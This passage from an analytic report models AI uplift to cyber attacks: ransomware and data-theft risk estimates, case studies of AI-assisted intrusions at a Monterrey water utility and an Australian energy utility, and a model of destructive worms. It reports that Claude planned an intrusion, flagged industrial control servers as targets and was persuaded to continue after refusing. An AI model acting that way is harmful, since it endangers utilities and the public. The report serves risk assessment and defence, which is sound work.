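| Moving between machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| All nine steps | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |
| Share of victims who pay | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Average ransom paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
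| Expected harm per year | $0.1 billion | $0.26 billion | $0.59 billion |

With late-2025 AI, expected harm rises about 2.5 times, although no single factor changes dramatically. There are 20% more groups, each group makes 8% more attempts, each attempt is 71% more likely to succeed, and each success does 12% more damage (1.20 × 1.08 × 1.71 × 1.12 = 2.5).

Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide an increase in risk among the factors that are multiplied to produce it. In this model, each factor's share is proportional to the logarithm of how many times larger it became. With the values in the table, the higher chance of success accounts for about 59% of the increase, the extra groups for 20%, the damage for 13% and the extra attempts for 8%. The number of attempts was not the largest contributor in any of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts expected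 the risk of arrest and a shortage of infrastructure to limit attempts. This expectation is hard to reconcile with the campaigns of 2026, in which one person's agents tried more than 1,200 websites.

In the full simulation, the 90% interval for expected harm with late-2025 AI runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion, a range of about 200 to one. The most common result is $103 million. Its closeness to the $102 million baseline doesn't show that AI makes no difference, because the two figures are calculated differently. The baseline multiplies the most likely value of every factor, which usually gives a different number from the most common result when all the factors vary. The comparison in the table uses the same calculation throughout.

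Across the nine scenarios, AI did not consistently help weaker or stronger attackers more. OC1 phishing had the largest increase with late-2025 AI, since the simulated experts thought models could already research recipients and write personal emails to them. Phishing and OC2 data theft had the largest increases in the number of attacks, but the chance of success for data theft didn't rise at all. If these estimates are right, AI mainly helps lone data thieves carry out more attacks of the same kind, which matters for total losses but doesn't by itself lead to bigger victims.

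### Small and large targets

In the first of the two pairs meant to test for target uplift, a ten-person group attacks either the small company described above or one with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion. The larger company has better security, and the attackers hope for a ransom of about $1 million instead of $100,000. As AI improved, the number of groups attacking small companies rose, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. Successful attacks on small companies also increased much more than those on large ones.

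Total risk for large companies even fell slightly with late-2025 AI, although the chance of a successful attack rose. This is partly because of how the simulated experts answered. They thought that the AI of the time could mislead attackers or slow them down, especially when setting the ransom. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower an average even if the most likely value stays the same. For example, if the baseline for some quantity is most likely ten but could be anywhere from one to 40, its average is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps ten as the most likely value but gives a range of seven to 13, the average drops to ten and expected harm falls by 26%.

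So the lower figure for large companies isn't evidence that AI protects them. The same problem affects espionage, where the simulated experts lowered all four main factors slightly. Murray and colleagues could reduce the problem by asking how each factor would change from its baseline, rather than for a whole new range. An expert who saw no effect would then leave the average unchanged.

In the other pair, a state-backed OC4 attacker sabotages an electricity company. The smaller company has about 500,000 customers, tens of thousands of whom lose power for hours or days. The larger has seven to nine million customers, about a million of whom lose power. The number of attackers grew more for the larger company than for the smaller one, particularly once AI could solve nearly all the benchmark tasks, which may be target uplift. However, the number of successful attacks grew less for the larger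 company, so more attackers might try without many more succeeding.

Even the smaller company in this pair is a utility with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. We can therefore infer little from the result about a town's water supply, and nothing about the hobbyists whom Murray and colleagues left out.

They also explain that their method has trouble with attacks that don't happen yet, because multiplying a baseline of zero attackers always gives zero. The alternative is to estimate the number of new attempts and their chance of success directly. Suppose AI led 20 hobbyists to make one attempt each per year, and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of causing $100 million of damage. Expected harm would rise from zero to $10 million a year. Experts would find both the number of attempts and the chance of success hard to estimate, but leaving the scenario out amounts to assuming that one of them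 is zero.

A more basic weakness of the pairs as a test of target uplift is that each scenario has its own attackers, so groups never choose between a small company and a large one. The model can't show whether an extra attack on a large company comes from a newcomer or from a group that has stopped attacking small ones. It also has no rule that increases attacks when they become more profitable. To measure target uplift properly, a model would need to start with one population of attackers, estimate the cost and likely payment for each kind of victim, and let the attackers divide their time among the kinds of victim.

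### Safeguards, defenders and rare disasters

All the estimates assume that attackers can use everything an AI model is capable of, with no refusals or blocked accounts. Murray and colleagues made this assumption because determined attackers could get past the safeguards of the time. They suggest that future versions could multiply the estimates by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access.

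That chance should apply only to the harm that AI adds. Suppose a quarter of attackers can get access and attackers are otherwise alike. With the figures of $100 million without AI and $260 million with it, expected harm is $100 million plus a quarter of the extra $160 million, or $140 million. Multiplying the whole $260 million by a quarter would give $65 million, which is less than the harm without AI, because it leaves out the attackers who are refused access and can still attack as they did before.

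Defences also stay the same in the model, however good AI becomes. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. This may be true of many small companies, but is less convincing for large ones with their own security teams. The model could include AI-assisted defence with a second set of estimates, but the experts would then have to answer even more questions.

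Rare disasters are another weak point, because the experts gave ranges for average damage, which don't easily capture an attack that does 1,000 times more damage than usual. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such cases separately. For individual attackers, this could matter more than any of the other changes, since a case like PowerSchool's can do more damage than many ordinary data thefts combined.

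The scenarios are also mostly separate. Only the broker scenario continues into another crime, because most of the harm happens after the broker has sold the passwords. Murray and colleagues estimated this later harm roughly, by assuming how often buyers use the passwords for ransomware and what those attacks cost. They propose linking the broker model to a ransomware model in future, but the two can't yet be linked directly because the ransomware groups they modelled get in through software flaws rather than with bought passwords.

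### Using the model in late 2026

The benchmarks have quickly become outdated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score set the Cybench level for current AI, solved 55% of the tasks that Anthropic tried. Newer models can complete 32-step attacks on simulated networks, so Cybench scores are probably close to the maximum. The BountyBench score was already out of date when Murray and colleagues used it.

Changing only the factors linked to Cybench to their values for nearly solved benchmarks would raise expected harm from about $260 million to only $280 million. Most of the remaining rise to $590 million depends on BountyBench. The method cannot distinguish a model that has solved both benchmarks from a stronger one, so the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardened network might not appear in its estimates at all. Results from simulated networks would be better inputs, though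 experts would still have to judge how they apply to real companies.

Real incidents offer only a loose check on the predictions. With the values in the table, late-2025 AI would more than double successful ransomware attacks on small companies, from 128 a year to about 280. Orange's count of extortion incidents was running about 41% higher in 2026 than in 2025. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the model assumes that every attacker in the scenario uses AI fully, and Orange's count covers many other kinds of attack. Anyone using the model to predict losses for 2026 would need to estimate how many attackers had adopted AI, and would probably get a much smaller increase.

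A simpler method might be to describe a new AI model to experts and ask how much damage it would do each year. Their estimates could account for better defences, arrests and attackers drawn in by high profits, all of which the SaferAI model leaves out. Small errors also build up when a calculation has many steps. If experts overestimated the probability of each of nine steps by 10%, the estimated probability of the whole attack would be about 2.4 times the true value.

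However, experts who give one overall number may be imagining different attacks. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing every estimate lets people find exactly where they disagree. In their ransomware model, for instance, a reader who thinks there are 20 groups rather than ten can double the total. It is probably best to ask experts for both the separate factors and the total. If the two answers differ by a factor of ten, the experts can look for the reason, which might be a mistake in one estimate or something missing from the model.

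Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their small-company scenario, at about $102 million a year, covers only around one five-thousandth of the estimated $500 billion annual cost of cybercrime. A developer could still use the structure with its own test results and refusal data, and new estimates from human experts. To model individual attackers, it would also need to add the combinations of weak attackers and important targets that SaferAI left out.

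## From office computers to control systems

Murray and colleagues considered hobbyist attacks on critical infrastructure too unrealistic to model. A month after they published, an attacker with no apparent knowledge of industrial equipment got into the office network of a Mexican water utility and, with help from AI, tried but failed to reach its control systems. Other attackers reached industrial controls in 2026, but mostly where the owners had connected the equipment to the internet, so the attackers did not have to go through an office network.

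### The water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into a series of Mexican government bodies. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11, plus a utility that supplies water and drainage to the Monterrey area. Other accounts count nine agencies. Gambit Security discovered the campaign while searching for traces that hackers had left in public, and found long conversations between the attacker and Claude, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Gambit then asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to study the break-in at the utility.

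Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files, mostly AI-written attack scripts. Claude planned the intrusion and wrote the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. The main tool was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, all based on publicly known methods. Claude rewrote parts of it when they failed. Dragos thinks AI cut the time to develop such tools from days or weeks to hours.

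The attacker had asked Claude for a general survey of the office network and hadn't mentioned industrial systems. Within hours of the break-in, Claude had found a server that passes data between the office and the control equipment and lets staff monitor and control that equipment. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that Claude recognised the link to critical infrastructure and recommended the server as a priority target. Only a single password protected the server. Claude compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them in two automated rounds, but both failed. The attacker went back to stealing data, and Dragos found no sign that anyone had reached the control systems.

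One failed attempt is very little evidence of how hard it is to cross from an office network to control systems. The 95% confidence interval for the chance of success, based on that single attempt, runs from 0% to 97.5%. The attempt failed because the right password wasn't on the lists. It might have worked against a utility that had kept the factory password, but the attacker would still have had to work out what to do with the equipment.

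The wider story calls for some caution. Gambit released its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, and Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it has a commercial interest in recommending that utilities use it. But its account is more credible because it also says that it hasn't seen an AI attack infrastructure independently, and that the models gave the attacker no new industrial capabilities.

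### What we know about the attacker

Dragos found no link to any known state or criminal group, and the attacker's consistent use of Spanish is the only clue to their identity. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a press report that describes a single hacker. According to that report, Anthropic banned several accounts, which could have belonged to one person or a group. An individual may therefore have carried out the attack on infrastructure, but nobody has established that.

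The attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of operational technology but may still have been a skilled hacker, as the reports contain little about their general ability. Dragos' main worry is about people who can already break into office networks. They far outnumber the people who know about industrial equipment, and an AI model that points out this equipment to them could turn many of them into potential attackers of infrastructure.

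### Why the crossing is hard

Help Net Security's *Cyber threats against energy sector surge as global tensions mount* (2025) cites a Sophos survey of 275 security and IT leaders at energy companies and utilities, in which 67% said ransomware had hit their organisation in the previous year. It adds that most breaches in the sector reached only office systems, so a risk model that counted every such attack as a threat to the power supply would greatly overstate the risk.

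The first obstacle is that a careful company keeps the two networks apart. The US advisory *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) recommends a buffer zone between them, one-way connections that let data out of the plant but nothing back in, and allowing only approved engineering computers to program the controllers. At a company that does all this, an intruder could steal every office password and still have no path to the pumps. Many companies don't take all these steps, partly because managers and contractors want to see the plant's data from elsewhere. The server in Monterrey was this kind of link between the two networks.

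An intruder who reaches the control systems then faces unfamiliar equipment, such as programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are small industrial computers that read sensors and operate machinery. PLCs use their own programming languages and communication protocols, which most criminals have never had a reason to learn. AI can help a lot with this because manufacturers publish their manuals.

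Manuals don't describe how a particular plant works, however. The number 40 in a controller's memory might be the speed of a pump at one plant and the level of a tank at another. An intruder who changed numbers at random could well stop something, but the staff might notice and take over by hand. Causing a chosen effect, such as contaminating the water without setting off an alarm, requires knowledge of that plant. An AI model can't get this knowledge from public documents, although it might get some of it from engineering drawings stolen from the office.

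Finally, plants have safety devices. An interlock prevents equipment from running in a dangerous combination, and an emergency shutdown system stops a process that exceeds safe limits. Some devices, such as pressure relief valves, are purely mechanical, so a hacker can't switch them off remotely. But others are themselves controllers, and the agencies list safety controllers among the models that attackers are targeting. Safety devices also protect people better than they protect the supply, since a shutdown that prevents an explosion may still leave customers without power or water.

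An invented example shows why a model should treat a fault and a chosen effect separately. Suppose an intruder in a utility's office network has a 5% chance of reaching the controls. Once there, the intruder has a 50% chance of causing a fault that costs $200,000 and a 5% chance of causing a chosen effect that costs $20 million. The expected harm per intrusion is then $5,000 from faults and $50,000 from chosen effects. If AI explained the equipment well enough to raise the chance of a fault to 80%, total expected harm would rise by only about 5%, but if AI doubled the chance of reaching the controls, the total would double.

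### A mistake at an Australian energy utility

An attacker can also disrupt a utility without meaning to. In June 2026, the suspected ransomware affiliate's agent left an Australian energy utility's firewall unreachable. Help Net Security reports that when the agent's first commands failed, it downloaded the firewall's whole configuration, edited it and uploaded the new version. Gambit Security, which investigated this case too, linked the attacker to The Gentlemen with medium confidence.

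There is no report of any effect on the energy supply, and the attacker may never have been near the control systems. The case still matters for a risk model because none of the obstacles above, apart from separated networks, protects against an accident. An agent could break a firewall without understanding how a power station works, and if the plant relies on a connection through that firewall, its operators might be unable to monitor their equipment or might stop it as a precaution.

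We know of one such failure in this attacker's six intrusions. That is a rate of 17%, with a 95% interval of 0.4% to 64%, and the investigators may have missed other mistakes. It's also unclear whether AI makes accidents more or less common. An agent can change a configuration faster than a person can check the change, but a criminal without an agent might have made a worse mistake or left the firewall alone.

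Murray and colleagues' two electricity scenarios cover only deliberate sabotage, so they leave out extortionists who cause an outage by accident.

### Controllers on the open internet

In an advisory published on 19 August 2026, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA reported that attackers were using AI to write scripts for Siemens controllers in US factories, energy companies, water systems and other sectors. The attackers searched for controllers reachable from the internet, then exploited known flaws and weak or factory-set passwords. They disguised their scripts as ordinary monitoring software. The agencies said the scripts could read and change a controller's memory, and that AI had "dramatically" reduced the expertise and time needed to write them.

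The agencies think the attackers were mostly exploring and preparing for later disruption. They don't describe any damage, name the attackers or say how many sites were involved. They also don't explain how they measured the reduction in expertise, so modellers can't convert "dramatically" into a number.

Events in July give some reason to suspect a state, but they don't identify the people described in the August advisory, who could be state hackers, criminals or both. That month, CISA warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting controllers from Siemens and two other makers, and on 26 and 27 July Minnesota had at least 30 cyber incidents involving water systems. Khaleej Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked* (2026) reports that cybersecurity experts suspected Iran of the attacks on local water systems. Federal officials did not formally blame Iran, and President Trump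 said he did not believe it was involved.

Attackers were getting into exposed control systems before anyone reported that they used AI to do it. In December 2025, US agencies and their foreign partners warned that pro-Russia hacktivists, who attack for a political cause, had reached control systems through badly protected remote connections. HSToday's *Joint Advisory Flags Pro-Russia Hacktivist Threats to Critical Infrastructure* describes their methods as unsophisticated and easy to repeat, and their victims as ranging from water treatment plants to oil wells. The groups also made up some of their claims, so a model shouldn't use their announcements to count successes. For exposed sites, the risk of a successful attack without AI is already well above zero, and a model should attribute only the increase over that risk to AI.

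Small sites are probably the most exposed. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Watters, chief executive of the cybersecurity company iCounter, says that a typical small utility has one IT person who looks after everything from email to the controllers. That person is unlikely to have time for the agencies' long list of recommendations.

### Freezers in 700 supermarkets

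On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers in supermarkets across France. The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* puts the number of stores at 700. The attackers lengthened the defrost cycle, which normally warms a freezer briefly to melt the ice, and some units reached 50°C. According to French reports summarised in Antena 3's *Cum au fost atacate sute de frigidere din magazinele din Franța*, they extended the cycle from one hour to eight, which would have delayed the alarms. At one store, the attack probably began around 11 pm. The heat set off a sprinkler there, and nobody noticed until a delivery driver found the storage area flooded at 4 am.

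This effect was deliberate, which makes it more serious in one respect than anything in the Monterrey or Australian cases. It was also fairly easy to achieve. A freezer already has a function that heats it, and the same controller does the same job in hundreds of stores, so an attacker who worked out how to spoil the food in one store could do it in all of them. Water treatment plants differ much more from each other, so knowledge of one is less useful at another.

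Nobody has confirmed that AI played any part. Gulf News' *Hackers raise supermarket fridge temperatures to 50°C in massive cyberattack* reports that the authorities hadn't identified the attackers, how they got in or which weakness they used. The scale isn't evidence of AI either, because an ordinary script can handle that many stores. A lone attacker must have automated the work or controlled many stores from one place, since spending five minutes on each store would have taken 58 hours.

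The attackers may have gone through a single supplier. The owner of Intermarché said the attack had affected a service provider that manages its refrigeration, according to Eastern Eye's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack that overheated fridges and destroyed food*. Or they may have reached each store's controller directly. Danfoss, the Danish manufacturer, said most of the affected equipment was too old to receive security updates. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack* reports that a scan in August had found 3,726 controllers of one Danfoss model on the public internet. If the attackers used a supplier, such a scan would miss part of the risk, because a controller that isn't exposed to the public internet can still accept commands from the supplier's system.

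Estimates of the damage vary widely. One manager threw away €3,000 worth of food, while two stores in Alsace lost €270,000 between them. Losses across all 700 stores would total €2.1 million at the first store's level and about €95 million at the average of the other two. Intermarché's chief executive spoke of tens of millions of euros across the country, according to NDTV Profit's *France Supermarkets Hit By Cyberattack As Hackers Raise Fridge Temperatures To 50°C*. That is plausible, since a total of €20 million would average about €29,000 per store. Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026) reports that prosecutors also linked the attack to fires, although Intermarché's owner had heard of none at its own stores.

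### Sorting the cases by attacker

| Case | Attacker | AI's role | Reached industrial controls? | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | Unknown; one person or a group | Planned the attack, wrote tools, found the link to the controls | No evidence of it | Data theft |
| Australian energy utility, June 2026 | Suspected criminal, linked to The Gentlemen with medium confidence | Ran commands and changed settings | None reported | Unreachable firewall |
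| Siemens controllers in the US, August 2026 | Not named | Wrote scripts | Yes, according to the agencies | No damage described |
| French supermarkets, October 2026 | Unknown | None confirmed | Yes | Spoiled food in 700 stores; reported fires |

None of the four is a confirmed attack by an individual. Only the Australian case has even a tentative attribution, to a criminal who could draw on an established gang. The cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often individuals with AI reach control systems. They are more useful for understanding how such attacks succeed or fail, because an individual can get into an exposed controller with a factory password as easily as a state can.

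### Numbers for a model

A model of these attacks needs at least three separate calculations:

**harm through the office = office intrusions × share that try for the controls × chance of crossing × damage per crossing**

**harm through exposed controls = exposed sites × share attacked × chance of success × damage per site**

**accidental harm = office intrusions × chance of a disruptive mistake × damage per mistake**

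The Monterrey case mainly concerns the share of intruders who try to reach the controls. Suppose intruders get into 1,000 utility offices a year. Without AI, 2% of them notice a route to the controls and try it, and 5% of those succeed, so one intruder a year crosses from the office to the controls. If AI raised the share who try to 40% and the success rate stayed at 5%, there would be 20 crossings a year. But the 380 newcomers may be less capable than the original 20, and if only 1% of the newcomers succeeded, there would be about five crossings. If Dragos is right that AI brings in many new attackers, the risk could therefore rise fivefold or twentyfold depending on how capable they are, and no published data shows which is closer.

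With the earlier figures for faults and chosen effects, each crossing causes $1.1 million of harm on average, so five crossings would cause about $5.5 million. If 0.5% of the 1,000 intrusions each led to a $2 million accident, accidents would cause $10 million. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a model that considers only attackers who want to reach the controls could miss most of the harm.

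The most useful figure for exposed controls would be the share of sites an attacker can reach, by type of equipment. The French attack gives a rough minimum for each chain, since every store that was hit must have been reachable. Carrefour said the attack affected 80 of its 6,000 stores, or 1.3%, while Monoprix put its share at 5%. A retail-wide average would hide this difference, which may be due to which controllers each chain bought and how long it kept them.

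A model should also allow for many small sites failing together. Suppose 50 small water systems have exposed controllers and an attack has a 40% chance of working on each. If the sites are independent, about 20 fail, and at $100,000 each the damage is $2 million. If they all have the same controller with the same flaw, there is a 40% chance that all 50 fail and a 60% chance that none do. The average is still 20. But if there aren't enough engineers and water tankers for 50 towns at once, the damage per site might triple, and expected harm would then be $6 million (0.4 × 50 × $300,000). A model that multiplied the average number of failures by $100,000 would give $2 million in both cases.

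### Does AI remove the need for expertise?

These cases could mean that AI has removed the barrier that protected industrial systems from ordinary hackers. In Monterrey, Claude identified the purpose of a server that the attacker didn't recognise. US agencies say the same about the scripts for Siemens controllers. WaterISAC, the water industry's body for sharing security information, warns in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* that AI increases the number of attackers who can target control systems.

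The other reading is that AI only speeds up known methods against sites that were already weak. Claude's tools in Monterrey relied on public techniques, and a password stopped them. The controllers in the August advisory had known flaws or poor passwords, and hacktivists had been getting into similar equipment with simple methods. The French attackers may not have used AI at all. WaterISAC accepts much of this, and says AI-assisted attacks have so far been neither autonomous nor highly sophisticated.

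I think the second reading fits the cases of 2026 better, although the first is right about some kinds of expertise. AI can already identify a piece of equipment for an attacker and write a script to communicate with it. Nobody has shown that it has enabled an attacker without industrial knowledge to cause a chosen effect at a well-separated plant. For now, a threat model should therefore include more attempts everywhere and a higher chance of success against exposed sites, but only a small increase in the chance of deliberate sabotage at a large utility. The estimate for sabotage should have a high upper end, because the attacker in Monterrey used AI models from January 2026 or earlier, and a newer one has since completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system.

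The two readings also suggest different defences. If weak sites are the problem, taking controllers off the internet and changing their passwords would prevent most of the harm, however good AI becomes. If the need for expertise was the main protection, utilities also need to detect intruders who get through, as Dragos recommends.

If an AI developer had filtered for users asking about water or power systems, it would have missed the Monterrey attacker, who never asked about either. Developers would also have to check what their agents find during a task. This seems feasible, since Claude identified the server as important without help. In one of the ransomware affiliate's other intrusions, Claude also recognised that it was working on a live system without confirmed authorisation and refused to continue, though the attacker later persuaded it to carry on.

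## GovAI's model of destructive worms

An attacker can harm a whole country without getting into a power company's control systems, because a worm can spread by itself to hospitals, ports and shops that its maker never chose to target. Halstead and Righetti studied how much AI could add to the risk from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines. They estimate that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled individuals to write the most powerful kind of exploit, expected damage from these worms would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. They argue fairly convincingly that being unable to write such exploits is the main thing holding individuals back. Their dollar estimate is much less reliable, because it depends on how many people could write the rest of a worm and would want to release it.

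An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it gives an attacker a high degree of remote control over a machine, needs no action by the victim and works on more than 10 million systems. Their model leaves out worms that spy, damage machinery or only clog networks with traffic, and it counts only economic losses.

### When individuals released worms

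Individuals used to release large worms fairly often. Halstead and Righetti start from a list of 17 major worms compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. Thirteen appeared between 1999 and 2004, and individuals released eight of those, though the attribution is tentative for five. The ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 infected about 50 million machines, and one study estimates that it took one person two weeks of work.

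Software companies then made worms much harder to write. Email providers began filtering out most malicious messages, which had carried the majority of the early worms. Microsoft made automatic updates the default in Windows XP, and the share of users with current updates rose from 5% to 90%. The average effort needed to develop a piece of malware grew from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018. Criminal groups or states released all four of the later worms on the list.

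The list includes a worm only if someone has publicly claimed that it did more than $800 million of damage, and the early claims often came from consultancies that didn't explain their methods. One worm from 2003 infected only about 21,000 machines, so it would have had to do about $38,000 of damage per machine to qualify. If people exaggerated damage more in those years than later, the list overstates the decline. But several early worms infected over a million machines, so the decline is probably real.

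### The 2017 leak

The best evidence that elite exploits are the bottleneck is that two major worms followed a leak of such exploits. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency. North Korea used one of the leaked exploits in the WannaCry worm four weeks later, and Russia used two in NotPetya in June. Johansmeyer's list has no other major worm since 2009.

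North Korea and Russia may have been unable to write such exploits themselves, or they may have saved their own for spying, since a worm exposes the exploit it uses and its maker can't use it quietly again. Halstead and Righetti aren't sure which explanation is right, but under either explanation, elite exploits were scarce even for states.

Prices also suggest that elite exploits are scarce. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for one. One of the leaked exploits reportedly took NSA analysts nearly a year, which Halstead and Righetti convert into a development cost of $100,000 to $1 million. That is at least ten times an OC2 budget. If many individual hackers could write these exploits, they would presumably sell enough of them to make the price collapse.

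However, the leak also shows that an exploit alone isn't enough to make a destructive worm. For several weeks anyone could download the NSA's exploits, and many machines were still unpatched, yet no individual is known to have released a worm as damaging as WannaCry. State hackers wrote WannaCry, and even they made serious mistakes. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry took between three and 25 person-months. If AI supplied only the exploit, writing the rest of the worm would become the bottleneck for most individuals. But they expect a model that is good at exploits to be good at the other code too, because both depend on general programming ability.

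A damaging worm might also work without an elite exploit. It could combine several weaker ones or rely on people to click on something. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes another kind of worm, a prototype that researchers built in an isolated virtual environment. Scientific American reports that worms like this don't depend on a single weakness, because the AI can learn as it goes. A developer that tested only for elite exploits could therefore miss any of these worms. Halstead and Righetti exclude worms that change their own code after release.

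### What a worm might cost

WannaCry infected about 230,000 machines in roughly seven hours before Marcus Hutchins activated a kill switch in its code. Nobody has rigorously measured its total cost, but Halstead and Righetti estimate it at $1 billion to $4 billion. They got the lower figure by scaling up the losses of English hospitals, and the upper one by assuming that each infected machine cost as much as in the NotPetya attack.

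NotPetya infected about 670,000 machines, three-quarters of them in Ukraine. Its cost is better documented, mainly because of a study by Crosignani and colleagues, which found that eight companies outside Ukraine lost $1.8 billion and businesses further down their supply chains lost another $7.3 billion in revenue. Together, these losses come to about $12.4 billion in 2026 money. A rougher method, based on a claim by Ukraine's finance minister, gives $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti give more weight to the study and estimate about $10 billion.

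Both worms could have done much more damage. WannaCry had a kill switch, and NotPetya's makers tried to limit the damage to Ukraine. Before either worm appeared, Microsoft had also released a fix for the flaws they exploited, which protected many machines.

The simplest way to estimate a worse WannaCry is to assume that it kept spreading at the same speed. The number of infected machines was doubling about every 1.2 hours, so after *t* more hours:

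**infected machines = 230,000 × 2^(t / 1.2)**

On this assumption, WannaCry would have infected about 24 million machines if it had spread for eight more hours, causing $210 billion in damage at the same cost per machine. If it had spread for 13 more hours instead, the damage would have been $3.9 trillion, nearly 5% of the world's yearly output, and the projected number of infections would have exceeded the roughly 400 million vulnerable machines.

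Halstead and Righetti give several reasons to reject the largest of these figures. One is that a worm slows down as it runs out of new machines to infect, so its growth follows an S-shaped curve. This slowdown has little effect in the early hours. With a ceiling of 400 million machines and the same initial growth, an S-curve gives 22 or 23 million infections after eight hours. After 13 hours it gives a little over 200 million, about half as many as the simple formula.

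The defenders' reaction could make a bigger difference. Companies would disconnect machines and install fixes once they heard about the worm. If that lengthened the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.4 hours, there would be about 2.3 million infections after eight hours instead of 24 million. An attacker could avoid some of this reaction by delaying the damage until the worm had spread, but that would make the worm harder to write.

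Damage also grows more slowly than infections. Suppose a company has to close when 10% of its computers stop working. If the worm then infects 90%, there are nine times as many infections, but the company has already closed. Cleaning 100 million machines also costs less than 100 times as much as cleaning one million, since technicians can reuse the same method.

The insurance market Lloyd's produced more detailed estimates in 2019. In its three scenarios, a worm reaches companies by email and encrypts their files, causing total losses of $85 billion, $159 billion and $193 billion. It infects between 250,000 and 613,000 companies and encrypts roughly 30 million to 73 million computers. The cost per computer is about $2,700, far below the $17,000 that Halstead and Righetti calculated for NotPetya. Lloyd's may have underestimated how far a worm spreads inside a company. It assumed that the worm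 would infect about 15% of computers at a typical victim, while NotPetya hit 90% of those at one Ukrainian bank.

Combining these estimates, Halstead and Righetti think the worst versions of the 2017 worms would have done about $100 billion of damage. Security software has improved since then, and Microsoft knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry. They use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion for a worm released today, but lower the bottom to $1 billion in some calculations.

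### Capability, willingness and damage

The risk model sorts attackers into the five classes that Halstead and Righetti adapted from RAND's scale. For each class, they estimate the chance that its members are capable of making a destructive worm and the chance that at least one of them would be willing to release it. Capability has two parts, writing the exploit and doing everything else. Multiplying these figures gives *p*, the chance that someone in the class releases a worm in a given year. The five classes then combine as follows:

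**chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)**

**expected damage = chance of at least one attack × damage per attack**

The table shows GovAI's own central estimates, assuming no further progress in AI. The numbers of actors come from the survey. The last column is the product of the three before it.

| Class | Number of actors | Can write the exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing | Attack in a year |
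|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1, hobbyists | About 1 million | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| TA2, individual professionals | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| TA3, groups of about ten | 100–1,000 | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| TA4, capable states | 10–50 | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| TA5, leading states | About 5 | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

For the capable states, for example, the calculation is 0.33 × 1 × 0.04, or 1.3%. The five classes together give a 4.2% chance of an attack each year, almost all of it from states. Expected damage is $420 million a year if an attack causes $10 billion in damage, or $6.3 billion a year if it causes $150 billion.

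The historical record suggests a higher chance, about 13% a year, based on two such worms in the 16 years from 2009 to 2025. Their combined damage averages about $0.7 billion a year over that period. But two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and both worms followed the same leak, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

If AI enabled 25% of individual professionals to write elite exploits and changed nothing else in the table, their chance of releasing a worm would rise from almost zero to 1.7% (0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85), and the total would rise from 4.2% to 5.8%. Expected damage would increase by only $160 million a year at $10 billion per attack, or $2.4 billion at $150 billion. If AI also raised their chance of writing the rest of the worm from 8% to 50%, the total would be about 14%, more than three times the baseline, and expected damage would increase by between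 $1 billion and $15 billion a year. A large increase in risk from individuals would therefore require AI to help with more than the exploit.

The model covers only the first major worm in a year. A first attack might prompt companies to improve their security, or it might inspire imitators, and Halstead and Righetti found these effects too hard to model. If imitators appeared quickly, the yearly damage would be higher than the model predicts.

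### How many people would release one

The hobbyists would be dangerous even if very few of them were willing to release a destructive worm. If one in 100,000 of the million hobbyists would do so, there would be about ten such people, and the chance of at least one would be over 99.99%. Between 1998 and 2005, individuals released four to nine worms with destructive motives, or about one a year. Some of these people apparently wanted to show off their skill. But only two of the 13 worms from those years directly damaged data, so these worms are weaker evidence that people would cause mass destruction.

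Criminal groups have more to lose. The Conficker worm infected about 10 million machines in 2008 and attracted so much attention that the gang behind it never used it for a major attack. Worms are also a poor way to collect ransoms. WannaCry's bitcoin accounts received only about $250,000, while North Korea stole up to $1.5 billion in a single targeted attack on a cryptocurrency exchange. States have to worry that a worm will spread to their own systems or their allies', as Russia's NotPetya worm did when it reached Russian companies.

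These considerations persuaded Halstead and Righetti that organised groups and states would rarely be willing, but their survey respondents disagreed.

| At least one actor is willing | Authors | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
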